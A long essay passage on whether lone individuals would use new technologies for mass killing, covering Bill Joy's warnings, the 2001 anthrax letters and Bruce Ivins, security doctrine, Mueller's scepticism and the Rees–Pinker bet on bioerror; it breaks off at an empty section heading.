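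Merkle's point is that the people who ignore a ban are not a random sample, so the independence assumption fails. If it held, a ban that cut the number of able people from the earlier example's 100 million to 10,000 would cut the expected number willing to commit mass murder from 100 to 0.01. For the ban to achieve nothing, about one in a hundred of the people who ignored it would have to want mass death, which seems far too high if most are merely ambitious or greedy. But the ban would also do harm that this calculation omits, because the responsible people who obeyed it would know less about how to defend everyone else.

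The roboticist Hans Moravec came closer to addressing motive when he debated Joy at Stanford in 2000. In the transcript, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (organism.earth), he points out that books have long explained how to make dynamite, and that the result has been "isolated incidents" that society learns to counter. He expected that an engineered disease would do considerable damage if someone released one, but that the world would mobilise a thousand times as many people against it as had created it.

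Dynamite is useful evidence because the ability to make explosives spread widely and few people used it to kill, but it is less reassuring about weapons that copy themselves. A society can live with a few bombers each decade because each kills relatively few people. It could not live with the same number of people releasing plagues. In answer, Joy told Walker that an attacker needs only one virus to get through, while the defender has to stop every one.

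Joy had softened his position by 2006. In his talk that year, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, he still wanted to limit individuals' access to "pandemic power", but he said that no limit would stop every crazy person and that society therefore also needed sensible defences. His venture capital firm raised $200 million the same year for biodefence and pandemic preparedness, including new vaccines and faster diagnosis. In 2000 he had dismissed such shields as unachievable or undesirable.

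### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 Joy and Kurzweil protested together in the New York Times after government and university scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus and published its full genome in an open database. Kurzweil was an unlikely ally because he had opposed broad relinquishment, warning in Communications of the ACM that it would leave terrorists with all the expertise. He did accept narrower limits, such as a guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.

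According to the extract on Boing Boing (2005), they called the publication "extremely foolish" and described the genome as "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction". They argued that making the virus from the published data would be easier than building an atomic bomb from a design, because it needed no plutonium or enriched uranium, but admitted that it would still be difficult.

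This is Joy's strongest example of KMD. He told Huang that, according to an article in Science, the virus was too dangerous to send by courier, so a laboratory that wanted to study it should rebuild it. Information had replaced the physical sample for trained scientists with laboratories, but this example is not evidence that an untrained person could rebuild the virus. Joy was also demanding much less than before, since he now wanted scientists to withhold particular information instead of abandoning whole lines of research.

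His view of who might attack had changed less. He told Huang that "individuals and small groups super-empowered by access to self-replicating technologies" could cause a pandemic, and that some had "revenge on their minds". He was living in New York on 11 September 2001 and took the attacks as a huge warning, although he described them as a collision between two early twentieth-century technologies, the aeroplane and the skyscraper. The hijackers showed that some people wanted mass death, but they did not need any of the technologies he feared.

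### What became of the forecasts

Joy's forecasts for nanotechnology failed. He expected molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, to become enormously lucrative by 2010, but the industry stayed with silicon. By 2003 he was telling Reiss that conventional silicon had at least another decade of progress left. He also thought a breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that would build almost any product molecule by molecule, was quite likely by 2020. Nobody has built one, and gray goo remains hypothetical. Kurzweil recalled in Partisan Review (2002) that a Nobel Prize-winning biologist had predicted self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil thought accelerating progress would bring it much sooner, but so far the biologist's prediction has been more accurate.

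Joy was partly right about robotics. He thought intelligent robots could be possible by 2030. No robot can yet build copies of itself unaided, so the robot species he feared is not close to existing, but he was much closer to being right about machine intelligence than his critics were. Brown and Duguid wrote in 2001 that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with a five-year-old's ability to learn and use language. AI systems now converse fluently, write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

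Joy set no date for the first attack by an extreme individual, but the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave a similar warning soon afterward, did. In the 26 years since Joy's essay, no individual or small group has caused mass destruction with genetic engineering, nanotechnology or robotics. That is too short a time to rule out a rare event, especially since Joy's prediction that people would make diseases at home has not come true.

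## The 2001 anthrax letters and the security writing that followed

Seventeen months after Joy's essay appeared, somebody mailed anthrax spores from a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey. Letters postmarked 18 September 2001 went to the television newsreader Tom Brokaw and the New York Post, and letters postmarked 9 October went to two Democratic senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Another letter, which nobody ever found, probably reached a tabloid publisher in Florida. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. If the US government is right that one man acted alone, this is the closest any case has come to a superempowered individual.

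The letters killed five people, far fewer than the 168 killed by the Oklahoma City truck bomb six years earlier, but they caused enormous disruption. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), some 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and a large sorting office in Washington stayed shut for 26 months. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the harm could not spread by itself in the way Joy feared. Brokaw and the senators survived. The dead were a photo editor at the Florida publisher, two postal workers, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, whose post had probably picked up spores from other mail.

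### The case against Bruce Ivins

In February 2010 the Justice Department and the FBI closed the investigation after concluding that Bruce Ivins had sent the letters alone. Ivins was a microbiologist who had spent more than 20 years at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, mostly working on anthrax vaccines. He took a fatal overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no jury heard the evidence.

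*Rachel Lieber* (Moughty, 2011) is an interview in which one of those prosecutors set out the case against Ivins. He had worked alone at night and at weekends far more than usual in the weeks around the mailings. He told investigators that he had been obsessed with a student sorority for decades and would drive three or four hours to walk around one of its houses. The Princeton mailbox stood a few yards from the sorority's premises there. No hair, DNA or toll-booth photograph placed him at the mailbox. The FBI's main scientific evidence was genetic, and it pointed to a flask of spores that Ivins had made and kept.

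The FBI had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review that work. The council's committee concluded in *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the spores coming from Ivins's flask, but some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently, and the data did not rule out other sources. The committee took no view on whether Ivins was guilty and did not examine the rest of the investigation. Its chair, Alice Gast, told reporters that the science was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011).

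ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins*, a joint investigation with two other news organisations, left much of the case unchallenged but reported that sceptics asked why a guilty man would have offered to help investigators. Prosecutors replied that he had given the FBI a misleading sample. The National Research Council judged the genetic evidence for that claim to be weaker than the Justice Department had said. The evidence still points to Ivins more than to anyone else, but no court has tested it, and any conclusions about motive drawn from the case depend on his being guilty.

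### What he might have wanted

The Justice Department traces Ivins's motive mainly to his job. By the summer of 2001 the army's anthrax vaccine was failing its potency tests, and managers were thinking of having him work on a different disease. One of them remembered him protesting, "I am an anthrax researcher!" Critics were blaming the vaccine for illnesses among veterans of the 1991 Gulf War, and he took this personally. He also felt abandoned by two colleagues he depended on emotionally.

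In the Department of Justice's *Transcript of Amerithrax Investigation Press Conference* (2008), Jeffrey Taylor, the US attorney for Washington, offered "one theory", that Ivins launched the attacks to make people suddenly realise they needed his vaccine. If that was the plan, it worked, because regulators approved the vaccine within a few months even though it did not meet the original standard. Such a plan would have required fear, with most people surviving to need the vaccine, and deaths would have helped only as far as they spread that fear.

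The wording of the letters is mixed evidence of the sender's intent. The September letters told the reader to take penicillin. The October letters named anthrax and said "YOU DIE NOW", but gave no medical advice. Both versions alerted the reader to the danger, so he could get treatment, which is odd if the sender wanted to kill as many people as possible. All four surviving letters also called for death to America and Israel and praised Allah. The Justice Department interprets these phrases as an attempt to make investigators suspect al-Qaeda.

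Other accounts of Ivins's motive differ. A federal judge authorised a panel of behavioural experts to study his psychiatric records. According to The Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*, they concluded that he wanted to take revenge on imagined enemies, including the news media, raise his own importance and rescue his research. Emptywheel's *FBI’s Shrinks-4-Hire* (2011), a hostile blog post, attacks the suggestion that he chose the two senators because they were Catholics who supported abortion rights. It relied on his wife's beliefs, and Ivins had arranged for $50,000 of his estate to go to Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, if his family did not cremate him. His lawyer, Paul Kemp, said in a report carried by WYSU (2008), a public radio station, that no suggested motive made sense to him.

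Ivins does not want mass death in any of these accounts. The worst intentions the Justice Department documented were threats against particular people. His therapist told a court that he had plotted revenge with poison as early as 2000, and in July 2008 he threatened people in a group therapy session. He would therefore fall outside the third term of the calculation of expected attacks, which counts only people who want mass death, but within a wider count of able people who will use a lethal agent for any reason.

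That wider share could be fairly high. An army microbiologist gave investigators the names of about a dozen researchers who might have had the skill and equipment to make the spores, and his list was certainly incomplete. Suppose the true number was 1,000 and only one of them attacked anyone in 20 years. That is one attack per 20,000 person-years, or 50 times the yearly rate of one in a million that *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* uses in Sotos's formula. One case cannot establish a rate, especially when it draws attention only because the attack happened. The figure of 1,000 is also a guess. The National Research Council found no scientific basis for estimating what skills the attacker needed, or whether the work required days or months.

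The case is clearer evidence against the hope that training and vetting will keep dangerous people away from dangerous materials. The panel found that by 1978 Ivins had sought treatment for psychiatric problems that should have disqualified him from the security clearance he needed to start at the laboratory in 1980. Cheap technology also did not free him from needing a state, since the army gave him a laboratory, two decades of practice and, if the FBI is right about the flask, the spores.

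### Attackers with a cause

American officials rewrote their security doctrine before anyone had identified the sender of the letters, and they did so with al-Qaeda in mind as the enemy. In the introduction to the new strategy, issued by the White House on 17 September 2002, President George W. Bush wrote that the gravest danger to the country lay "at the crossroads of radicalism and technology". Enemies had once needed great armies, he wrote, but "shadowy networks of individuals" could now bring chaos to America for less than the price of a tank. This is Friedman's idea of the super-empowered angry man stated as official policy, although Bush wrote about networks rather than a person acting alone.

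The administration treated radicalism as a motive for mass killing. The *National Security Strategy* (2002) describes mass civilian casualties as "the specific objective of terrorists". It argues that the threat of retaliation will not stop people who seek martyrdom and have no state to lose. But it also quotes a speech in which Bush said that America's enemies wanted catastrophic weapons "to blackmail us, or to harm us, or to harm our friends". Blackmail is a different aim from mass killing, because a blackmailer wants concessions and has less to bargain with once he has used the weapon.

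The administration also treated terrorists and hostile governments largely as one problem, arguing that some states both sponsored terrorism and sought such weapons. It claimed a right to strike before a threat had fully formed, and six months later the United States invaded Iraq, where inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons it had gone to remove. Attacking a government might deprive a terrorist group of a supplier, but it could not stop a man with access to an American army laboratory.

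The retired Marine colonel T. X. Hammes gave the letters a much larger part in his argument. He was one of a group of authors who divide modern war into generations. *Fourth Generation Warfare Evolves, Fifth Emerges* (Hammes, 2007), published in the army journal Military Review, says that insurgents in the fourth generation use political, economic, social and military networks to persuade an enemy's leaders that their goals are out of reach or not worth the sacrifice. Hammes expected fifth-generation warfare (5GW) to be waged by "super-empowered individuals or small groups" who were loyal to a cause instead of a nation. He wrote that the anthrax letters "may have been the first 5GW attack".

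Hammes reasoned that the letters were the work of one person or very few, because an enormous investigation had produced no arrest and a larger group would have leaked. The FBI also concluded that Ivins acted alone. Hammes wrote that the attacker had acted "in support of an unknown cause". He had no evidence of a cause, but his theory of fifth-generation warfare required one. If the Justice Department is right, Ivins acted largely for the sake of his own career.

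Hammes treated motive as a guide to how armed groups would behave. He used categories from a United Nations manual: reactionary groups, which defend a community; opportunistic groups, which want power or money; and ideological groups, such as al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo. He thought ideological groups were the most dangerous and "essentially impossible to deter", because their beliefs could justify any weapon and promised members either protection or a reward after death. A group defending its own people might hesitate to release a disease that could kill them. Under these categories, a man who spread anthrax to save his vaccine programme was an opportunist, and Hammes considered opportunists less likely to turn biotechnology into a weapon.

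### Crime and disruption

In *Brave New War* (2007), John Robb, a former Air Force officer, was less interested in body counts than in economic damage. He described attackers who spend very little to sabotage an oil pipeline or knock out a power grid and cost everyone else a fortune. Joyner (2007), in a review also titled *Brave New War*, explains that Robb saw terrorism, insurgency, drug smuggling and organised crime as parts of a single guerrilla movement. Hammes gives the example of about 20 Nigerians who took hostages from a Shell oil platform in 2006. Shell shut down its production in the Niger Delta, and world oil prices jumped.

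Smugglers need customers, hostage-takers need someone to pay them, and a group that wants to make a government look helpless can do it with a blackout. All these groups have good reasons to limit killing, so their methods would be far more common than mass murder. But evidence that disruption is getting cheaper is not evidence that anyone wants to commit mass murder.

*Open-source warfare*, another review, nevertheless quotes Robb predicting that technology would culminate in "the ability of one man to declare war on the world and win", perhaps in as little as 20 years, which would be by 2027. The forecast concerns ability, and it is hard to see what winning would mean for someone with no followers to govern and no ransom to collect. The reviewer for City Journal agreed that the trend was real, observing that one man with an AK-47 is probably a match for a hundred Roman legionaries. That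 is true, but as with Moravec's dynamite, hardly any of the many millions of people with access to a rifle have gone to war with the world.

The National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies, adopted both ideas in *Global Trends 2030* (2012). It expected individuals and small groups to gain access to precision weapons, cyber weapons and biological agents, which would enable them to commit large-scale violence that only states had once been capable of. However, it imagined the users of these weapons as experts selling their skills to the highest bidder, and terrorists seeking economic and financial disruption more than mass casualties.

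If experts sold their skills, the calculation of expected attacks would change. The expert would need only greed, and the customer only money and a wish to do harm, so the ability to attack would go to people who had already decided to do so. This would violate the assumption that ability and intent are independent. But the customer would still have to find a seller, trust him and get his consent, and a seller who would help to steal from a bank might well refuse to help with a plague.

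*The Future of Violence* (2015), by Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution and the Harvard law professor Gabriella Blum, covers the widest range of motives. Wittes and Blum argue that networked computers, drones and biotechnology create a world of "many-to-many" threats, in which anyone can attack anyone else from anywhere. They cite Luis Mijangos, a Californian hacker who broke into the computers of many women and girls and used intimate pictures to extort more from them. His case is solid evidence that technology multiplies the number of people a single criminal can hurt, but it does not show how many he would have been willing to kill. In their biological scenarios, Wittes and Blum have to imagine a willingness to kill on a large scale.

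Wittes and Blum conclude that people need a strong state to protect their liberty from one another, and that companies and private citizens must take on some of the defence. Because they make no assumption about what the attacker wants, their proposals would be useful against extortionists even if no mass killer ever appeared. For the same reason, the book is little help in estimating how many such killers there will be.

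### An attacker who wants to rule

Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official under President Reagan, thought most people were worrying about the wrong attacker. In *Annihilation from Within* (2006), he feared a "cunning tyrant" who would get hold of a few weapons of mass destruction, destroy his own country's government and take its place. According to the publisher's summary, such a man would have no interest in blowing up landmarks or hijacking aeroplanes. He would use mass death to create the chaos in which he could take over.

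Iklé could draw on the examples of several twentieth-century tyrants who used a national disaster to gather violent followers. Such ambition is also easier to understand than a wish to kill everybody. In Columbia University Press' *An Interview with Fred Iklé*, he accepted that a competent intelligence service would probably discover the plot, but added that aspiring dictators who are determined, ruthless and cunning "are not easily dissuaded".

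Iklé's attacker needs a lot of help, though. *Event Horizon*, a review in The National Interest, calls him an "ambitious tyrant-madman" and describes supporters he has planted in the government beforehand and tougher ones who seize power afterwards. Any of them could betray him. He also relies on nuclear bombs, which need the rare materials that Joy expected future attackers to do without. And he needs a country worth ruling, with soldiers and officials to obey him, so it would be foolish for him to release a disease he could not stop. Iklé's book makes a reasonable case for guarding against a nuclear-armed coup, but an attacker who only wanted to kill people would have no use for a coup.

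### The unstable individual

The Millennium Project, an international futures think tank, came closest to naming that person with its term SIMAD, short for "single individual massively destructive". The term specifies one attacker and a huge amount of harm but no motive. The project's proposals give a better idea of whom it had in mind, since they include better mental-health care and education as well as technology to detect preparations for an attack.

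Finding such a person in advance would be difficult. The experts who studied Ivins did not try to draw up a profile of a bioterrorist, and none of them believes that such a profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). They also found that his psychiatric history should have kept him out of the laboratory. The two positions are consistent, because an employer can check the records of a few people who handle anthrax without a theory of what bioterrorists are like.

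Screening the people able to carry out an attack becomes much less effective as more people gain that ability. If a screening method wrongly flagged one person in a hundred, it would flag ten innocent people in a workforce of 1,000, and investigators could interview them all. It would flag a million among the 100 million able people in the earlier example, which is too many to interview.

In *World at Risk* (2008), a commission that Congress set up on weapons of mass destruction drew on the letters to advise the government to worry more about biologists becoming terrorists than about terrorists learning biology. The advice suited 2001, when few people outside laboratories like the one where Ivins worked could have done what he allegedly did. The commission also warned that, without urgent action, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of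 2013. No attack on the scale it feared had taken place by then.

### Mueller's objection

The political scientist John Mueller thought that nearly all of this was exaggerated. In *Overblown* (2006), he pointed out that international terrorism had killed about as many Americans since the late 1960s as lightning or accidents involving deer had. He argued that the reaction to terrorism usually did more damage than the terrorists did. The Iraq war, which killed more Americans than the attacks of 11 September, is a strong example.

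Mueller made a more detailed argument about terrorists' ability in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). He counted 20 hurdles that a terrorist group would have to clear to build and set off a nuclear bomb. If the group had an even chance at each hurdle, its chance of clearing them all would be about one in a million; at one in three, about one in 3.5 billion. As evidence of what terrorists choose to use, he cited a memo on an al-Qaeda computer that advised members to use what was available instead of pining for what was out of reach.

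Mueller's argument is strong for nuclear weapons, where several of the hurdles involve material that governments guard. It is weaker for a technology that helps with every step at once, because the chances of clearing each hurdle are multiplied together. If the chance of clearing each one rises from one half to nine tenths, the chance of clearing all 20 rises from one in a million to about 12 per cent. Mueller's calculation does not show whether any technology could do that outside software. It also leaves out the number of attempts.

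The usual reply to Mueller is that past deaths are a poor guide to the risk of a rare event that would kill enormous numbers of people. The judge Richard Posner had argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that a society should weigh such dangers by multiplying the loss by its probability, even when the probability is small and uncertain. Lightning deaths hardly vary from year to year, so an average describes them well. If there were a one in 10,000 chance each year that somebody would kill ten million people, the average would be 1,000 deaths a year, but centuries would most likely pass without any.

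Posner's method justifies some planning, but it supports the alarmists less than they tend to assume. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the average drops to ten deaths a year, and nobody in the 2000s had good grounds for choosing that probability over the higher one. Vice-President Dick Cheney avoided the problem by ignoring probability. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, he held that if there was a one per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. This multiplies the expected loss by a hundred, and the same rule would justify almost any war.

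Better disease monitoring is worth paying for on either estimate, because it also helps against natural epidemics. But other precautions can add to the danger they address. The United States responded to the anthrax letters by building many more laboratories for research on dangerous germs, which increased the number of people who worked with such germs, as Ivins had.

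## Martin Rees's prediction and the bet with Steven Pinker

In 2002, the year after the anthrax letters, Martin Rees bet that a biological attack or accident would kill a million people by 2020. He called such an accident "bioerror". Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, admitted that he was no expert on biology. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side of the bet in 2017. It came due at the end of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin nobody had established.

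### One loner too many

Rees set out his reasons in *Our Final Century* (2003), published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*. In Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, an interview about the book, he estimated a 50 per cent chance that, within the century, civilisation would suffer a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, but he thought extinction unlikely.

Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", so that one person's irrationality or mistake could kill everyone. He doubted the world would get that far, because such an unstable situation would collapse first, like a very high house of cards. He expected that long before then, millions of people would be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day. Much of the damage would come from fear, as the media amplified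 each attack and people realised that nobody could prevent the next.

In the book's preface, which the bookseller eCampus reproduces, Rees wrote that some individuals would have the power to cause such events "perhaps within a decade". At a meeting in early 2003, according to Times Higher Education, he said that in 20 to 25 years (2023 to 2028) ordinary people would hold power comparable with that of nuclear-armed states. Both forecasts concern ability, so the absence of an attack does not refute them.

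Rees openly assumes that the supply of people with destructive motives is fixed. He wrote that people's minds and personalities might have changed by mid-century, but that "one thing is unlikely to change": there would still be embittered loners and dissident groups, and one such loner could be one too many. He told Vision that a small fraction of people had always had destructive tendencies, but that the damage each could do had been limited.

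In the same interview he hoped that society would evolve so that fewer people were disaffected, and he thought the share could fall, though not to zero. A smaller share makes little difference to his argument, because if technology multiplies the number of able people by 1,000, halving the share who are embittered still leaves 500 times as many dangerous people as before. The philosopher Toby Ord reasons similarly in an interview that Thorstad (2023) quotes and criticises in *Exaggerating the risks*. Ord says that the pool of people who might include someone with "omnicidal tendencies", a wish to kill everyone, grows "thousands or millions of times larger" as biotechnology spreads. His argument also needs the independence assumption.

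### Virus writers, arsonists and village idiots

Rees thought an attack would not need an organised network, "just a fanatic or weirdo with the mindset of those who design computer viruses". He has also compared the attacker to an arsonist. Both comparisons make the motive seem fairly common, because many people have written viruses or started fires.

But hardly any virus writers wanted to kill anyone. Many of those active in 2003 were showing off or enjoying the disruption. They never saw their victims and could not be infected by what they released. Someone who enjoys wrecking strangers' computers might be appalled at the idea of killing anyone. An arsonist may want revenge, excitement or insurance money, and usually burns one building. Comparisons with virus writers and arsonists are a good reason to expect reckless damage, but a poor guide to how many people would start an epidemic. The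 mix of motives among virus writers also changed, as criminals who wanted money soon displaced many of the hobbyists.

Rees returned to the subject in his book *On the Future* (2018). In a Carnegie Council discussion of the book, also titled *On the Future* (2018), he worried that in biology and computing "whatever can be done will be done somewhere by someone". Taken literally, this makes motive irrelevant. Gwern's observation that terrorists pass over deadlier methods counts against the claim.

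Rees's best-known line on the subject, which he also used in CSER's *Sunday Times interview Martin Rees*, is that "the global village will have its village idiots". The phrase covers fools who mean no harm as well as fanatics and vandals, so it suits a warning about bioerror but makes it harder to say how many attackers Rees expected. By then he was also naming AI, in Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, among the technologies that could let one person trigger a catastrophe.

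Rees had little faith in regulation, which he thought would be as hard to enforce worldwide as drug laws. Drug laws fail largely because so many people want drugs. Hardly anyone wants a plague, but the equipment that could make one will spread anyway because a great many people want the medicines and research it also makes possible.

### The terms

Rees made two versions of the prediction. In the book, he says he bet $1,000 that by 2020 an instance of bioerror or bioterror "will have killed a million people". *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, a post on the blog Hennessy's View, quotes the passage, though the post is badly wrong about vaccines.

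The version on the Long Bets website, which Pinker accepted in 2017, is different. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), their joint article for the New Statesman, gives its terms. A single case of bioterror or bioerror had to cause a million "casualties" in the space of six months, and those six months had to begin before the end of 2020. The stake was $400, and the winnings would go to charity. Under the small print, which Ostertag reproduces on his blog, the count should ideally include "victims requiring hospitalization" and leave out indirect deaths. If several health authorities published figures, the highest would apply.

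The change from "killed" to "casualties" made the bet easier for Rees to win. A disease that killed one in ten of the people it hospitalized would cause a million casualties with about 100,000 deaths. The six-month limit made the bet harder to win, because an epidemic that killed a million people over five years would meet the book's wording but might not meet the bet's.

Rees wrote that he fervently hoped to lose.

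### Pinker's reasons

Pinker had written two books on the long decline of violence, disease and poverty, and he took the bet partly because he thought predictions of disaster were biased. He argued that people think an event is likely if they can easily imagine it, and that audiences treat pessimists as serious and responsible but optimists as naive. He blamed these habits for a long list of false alarms, including nuclear war between the superpowers, the population bomb, weekly attacks on the scale of 11 September and the Y2K bug, which was supposed to cripple computers on 1 January 2000.

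In *Doomsday Is Not Coming*, an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker adds that any probability an expert gives for an unprecedented disaster mostly reflects the expert's own confidence. He also argues that false alarms do harm. Fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped justify the 2003 invasion, and people who think humanity is doomed have less reason to reduce any risk. This is good advice about forecasts in general, but it does not show whether a particular forecast is wrong.

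His next reason was the historical record. If an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, he wrote, the odds are against it. He counted two successful cases of bioterrorism: the Rajneeshee cult, which made 751 people ill and killed none, and the anthrax letters, which killed five. A leak of anthrax from a Soviet weapons programme had killed another 66. This was a strong argument for a bet with about three years left, but it gets weaker over longer periods if Rees was right that many more people were gaining the ability to cause such an event.

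Pinker also invoked Murphy's law, arguing that lone evil geniuses rarely achieve technological feats and that mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance tend to stop complicated plots. Working alone, as Rees's loner does, removes the risk of defection but leaves nobody else to catch mistakes.

Pinker's most important reason concerns motive. He argued that few people are eager for senseless destruction, because otherwise every city would have bombings, shootings and sabotage every day instead of the occasional attack that makes headlines. Even fewer, he wrote, also have "the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a superbug".

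This is sound as an argument about motive. Nearly anyone can drive a car into a crowd or set fire to a building, so the number of such attacks depends mainly on how many people want to carry one out and go through with it. There are few attacks, so there must be few such people.

But the rate of attacks could be alarming even if they don't happen every day. If a city of a million people had one attack a day, each by a different person, about one resident in 2,700 would carry out an attack in a given year. The table compares that rate with two much lower ones. The last column applies each rate to the 100 million able people from the earlier example.

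| Share of people who would attack in a given year | Attacks a year in a city of a million | Willing attackers a year among 100 million able people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,700 | about 365 | about 36,500 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1 |

At the lowest rate, a large city would see one senseless attack a century. But at that same rate, if 100 million people could start an epidemic, one of them would be willing to do it every year. That estimate is probably too high, since most people who would drive into a crowd would presumably not try to kill millions. However, the record of easy attacks could also miss some people who would, because a man who wants to kill most of humanity may see no point in running over a dozen strangers.

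Pinker's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how few people have the skill, and Rees disagreed with him on this point. Rees predicted on Long Bets that "thousands - even millions - of people" would be able to cause a biological catastrophe by 2020. The joint article mentions a Canadian team that in 2018 reported synthesising the extinct horsepox virus, and says that hundreds of laboratories study and modify dangerous germs. This makes thousands believable but is not evidence for millions, because the people involved are trained scientists with laboratories.

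### Replies from Rees and Torres

In the joint article, Rees replied that steady progress can create false confidence. An investor can lose many years of gains in one crash, and rare but extreme events similarly account for most of the risk in biotechnology. Pinker agreed that pandemics and wars have a "thick tail", meaning that the worst cases are unlikely but not astronomically so. He argued that lone geniuses seldom succeed, but Rees answered that even one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

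Like Posner's method, this is a good argument for taking precautions even if Pinker is right about motive, but it is not a reason to think an attack is more likely.

Rees and Pinker also agreed that governments, and even terrorist groups with specific aims, would hesitate to release a disease because nobody can predict how far it will spread. That leaves what they call a "deranged loner" with biotech expertise, who might think there are too many humans and not care who becomes infected. Such a person must be far rarer than the computer virus writers Rees had in mind in 2003.

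Phil Torres, who writes about threats to humanity's survival, attacked part of Pinker's chapter on that subject in *Enlightenment Now* almost sentence by sentence. In *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter*, Torres accuses Pinker of quoting people out of context and arguing against positions that nobody holds. Torres points out that many of the scholars who worry most about catastrophe are enthusiastic about technology and, like Pinker, regard the dangers as problems to solve. Torres also defends Rees's even odds for civilisation as a conditional warning, like a doctor telling a patient to change his habits.

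On Y2K, Torres notes that the newspaper article Pinker cites found legitimate concerns as well as exaggeration, and that the US Senate's final report credited government and industry with averting a crisis, at a cost of about $100 billion. Pinker had already countered this argument in his book, writing that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no trouble either.

Torres's critique is less useful on attackers. Torres writes that "a growing number of lone wolves and terrorist organizations" are gaining the capacity for ever greater harm. If so, Pinker's estimate of the fraction of people with the necessary skills will become outdated, but his evidence that few people want senseless destruction still stands. Torres also warns that the absence of past catastrophes can mislead, because nobody would be left to record one that killed everyone. That is true of extinction,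 but an attack that killed a million people would leave billions of witnesses, so the argument does not support Rees's side of the bet.

Pinker dismissed related criticisms that Torres made in Salon. In an email printed in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he wrote that Torres was trying to make a career out of warnings about AI and had answered Pinker's arguments only with appeals to authority.

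### COVID-19

COVID-19 easily passed the threshold. In The Spectator Australia's *Wuhan wager* (2024), the science writer Matt Ridley counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. These deaths would also have met the book's stricter wording, "killed".

But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. Pinker would win if it had jumped to humans from an animal, and Rees would win if it had leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which would count as bioerror. When the bet came due in the first week of 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, but the two men agreed at once to wait because they could not dismiss the possibility of a leak. That June they wrote that the bet might never be settled, given the scientific uncertainty and the secrecy of the Chinese authorities.

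The bet also had no rule for deciding a disputed cause. In *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, Pinker (2024) explained that neither man had expected events to be so ambiguous. They eventually borrowed a rule from the forecasting site Metaculus. According to Ridley, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 listed public health agencies had said that the pandemic more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. Metaculus' question *Health agencies claim COVID lab origin* (2020) resolved as "No" in early January 2025, so Pinker won.

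By then both men leaned towards a laboratory origin, which would have made Rees the winner. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted that way, and Pinker put the probability at 0.6. But the bet depended on health agencies taking a position, and as Ridley pointed out, most had expressed no view. One of the 11, Public Health England, no longer existed. Rees told Ridley he hoped nobody would find out what had happened, because identifying a culprit would worsen relations between the United States and China.

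Whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory is still an open scientific question. Fortune's *Beijing pushes back as U.S. house lawmakers support COVID Chinese lab leak* (2024) reported that a US congressional inquiry backed the laboratory explanation in December 2024 and that China rejected its findings. In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* discussed another bet on the origin of COVID-19 and observed that people rarely change their minds without overwhelming evidence.

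### Accidents and attackers

In 2021 a commentator for UnHerd argued that if a bioerror had caused the pandemic, it would be wise to pay more attention to people like Rees than to Pinker. That is reasonable advice about laboratory safety. But if the virus did leak, the people responsible were trained scientists at a state institute who meant no harm. Ridley, who thinks Rees deserved to win, says they were not bioterrorists. The number of such accidents depends on how many laboratories handle dangerous viruses and how careful they are, not on whether anyone wants mass death.

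Rees's statement on Long Bets stressed "individual weirdos" as well as organised terrorists. The bet covered both bioterror and bioerror, so he could have won it because of an accident, even if no such person existed.

Pinker's win is weak evidence about the danger Rees feared. If the chance of a deliberate attack with a million casualties had been 2 per cent in every year from 2003 to 2020, which is very high, the chance of getting through all 18 years without one would still have been about 70 per cent. From the middle of 2017, when Pinker's side of the bet had about three and a half years to run, it would have been about 93 per cent. At even stakes, he needed only to be more than 50 per cent sure of winning, so the bet could have been a good one even if the world was as dangerous as Rees feared.

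A bet about malicious individuals would have to exclude accidents and set a much lower threshold. It could count serious attempts, including failed ones, because dozens of attempts would give some idea of how often people try, which a single catastrophe or its absence cannot do.

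## Two models of how many people would destroy the world

Rees and Pinker argued about how many people could start an epidemic, but neither put a number on how many would want to. Sotos did so in a 2017 paper and Bostrom in a 2019 paper, both published during the years of the bet. Sotos used an equation and Bostrom used a thought experiment, and both concluded that a tiny share of willing people could end civilisation once enough people had the means.

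### Easy nukes

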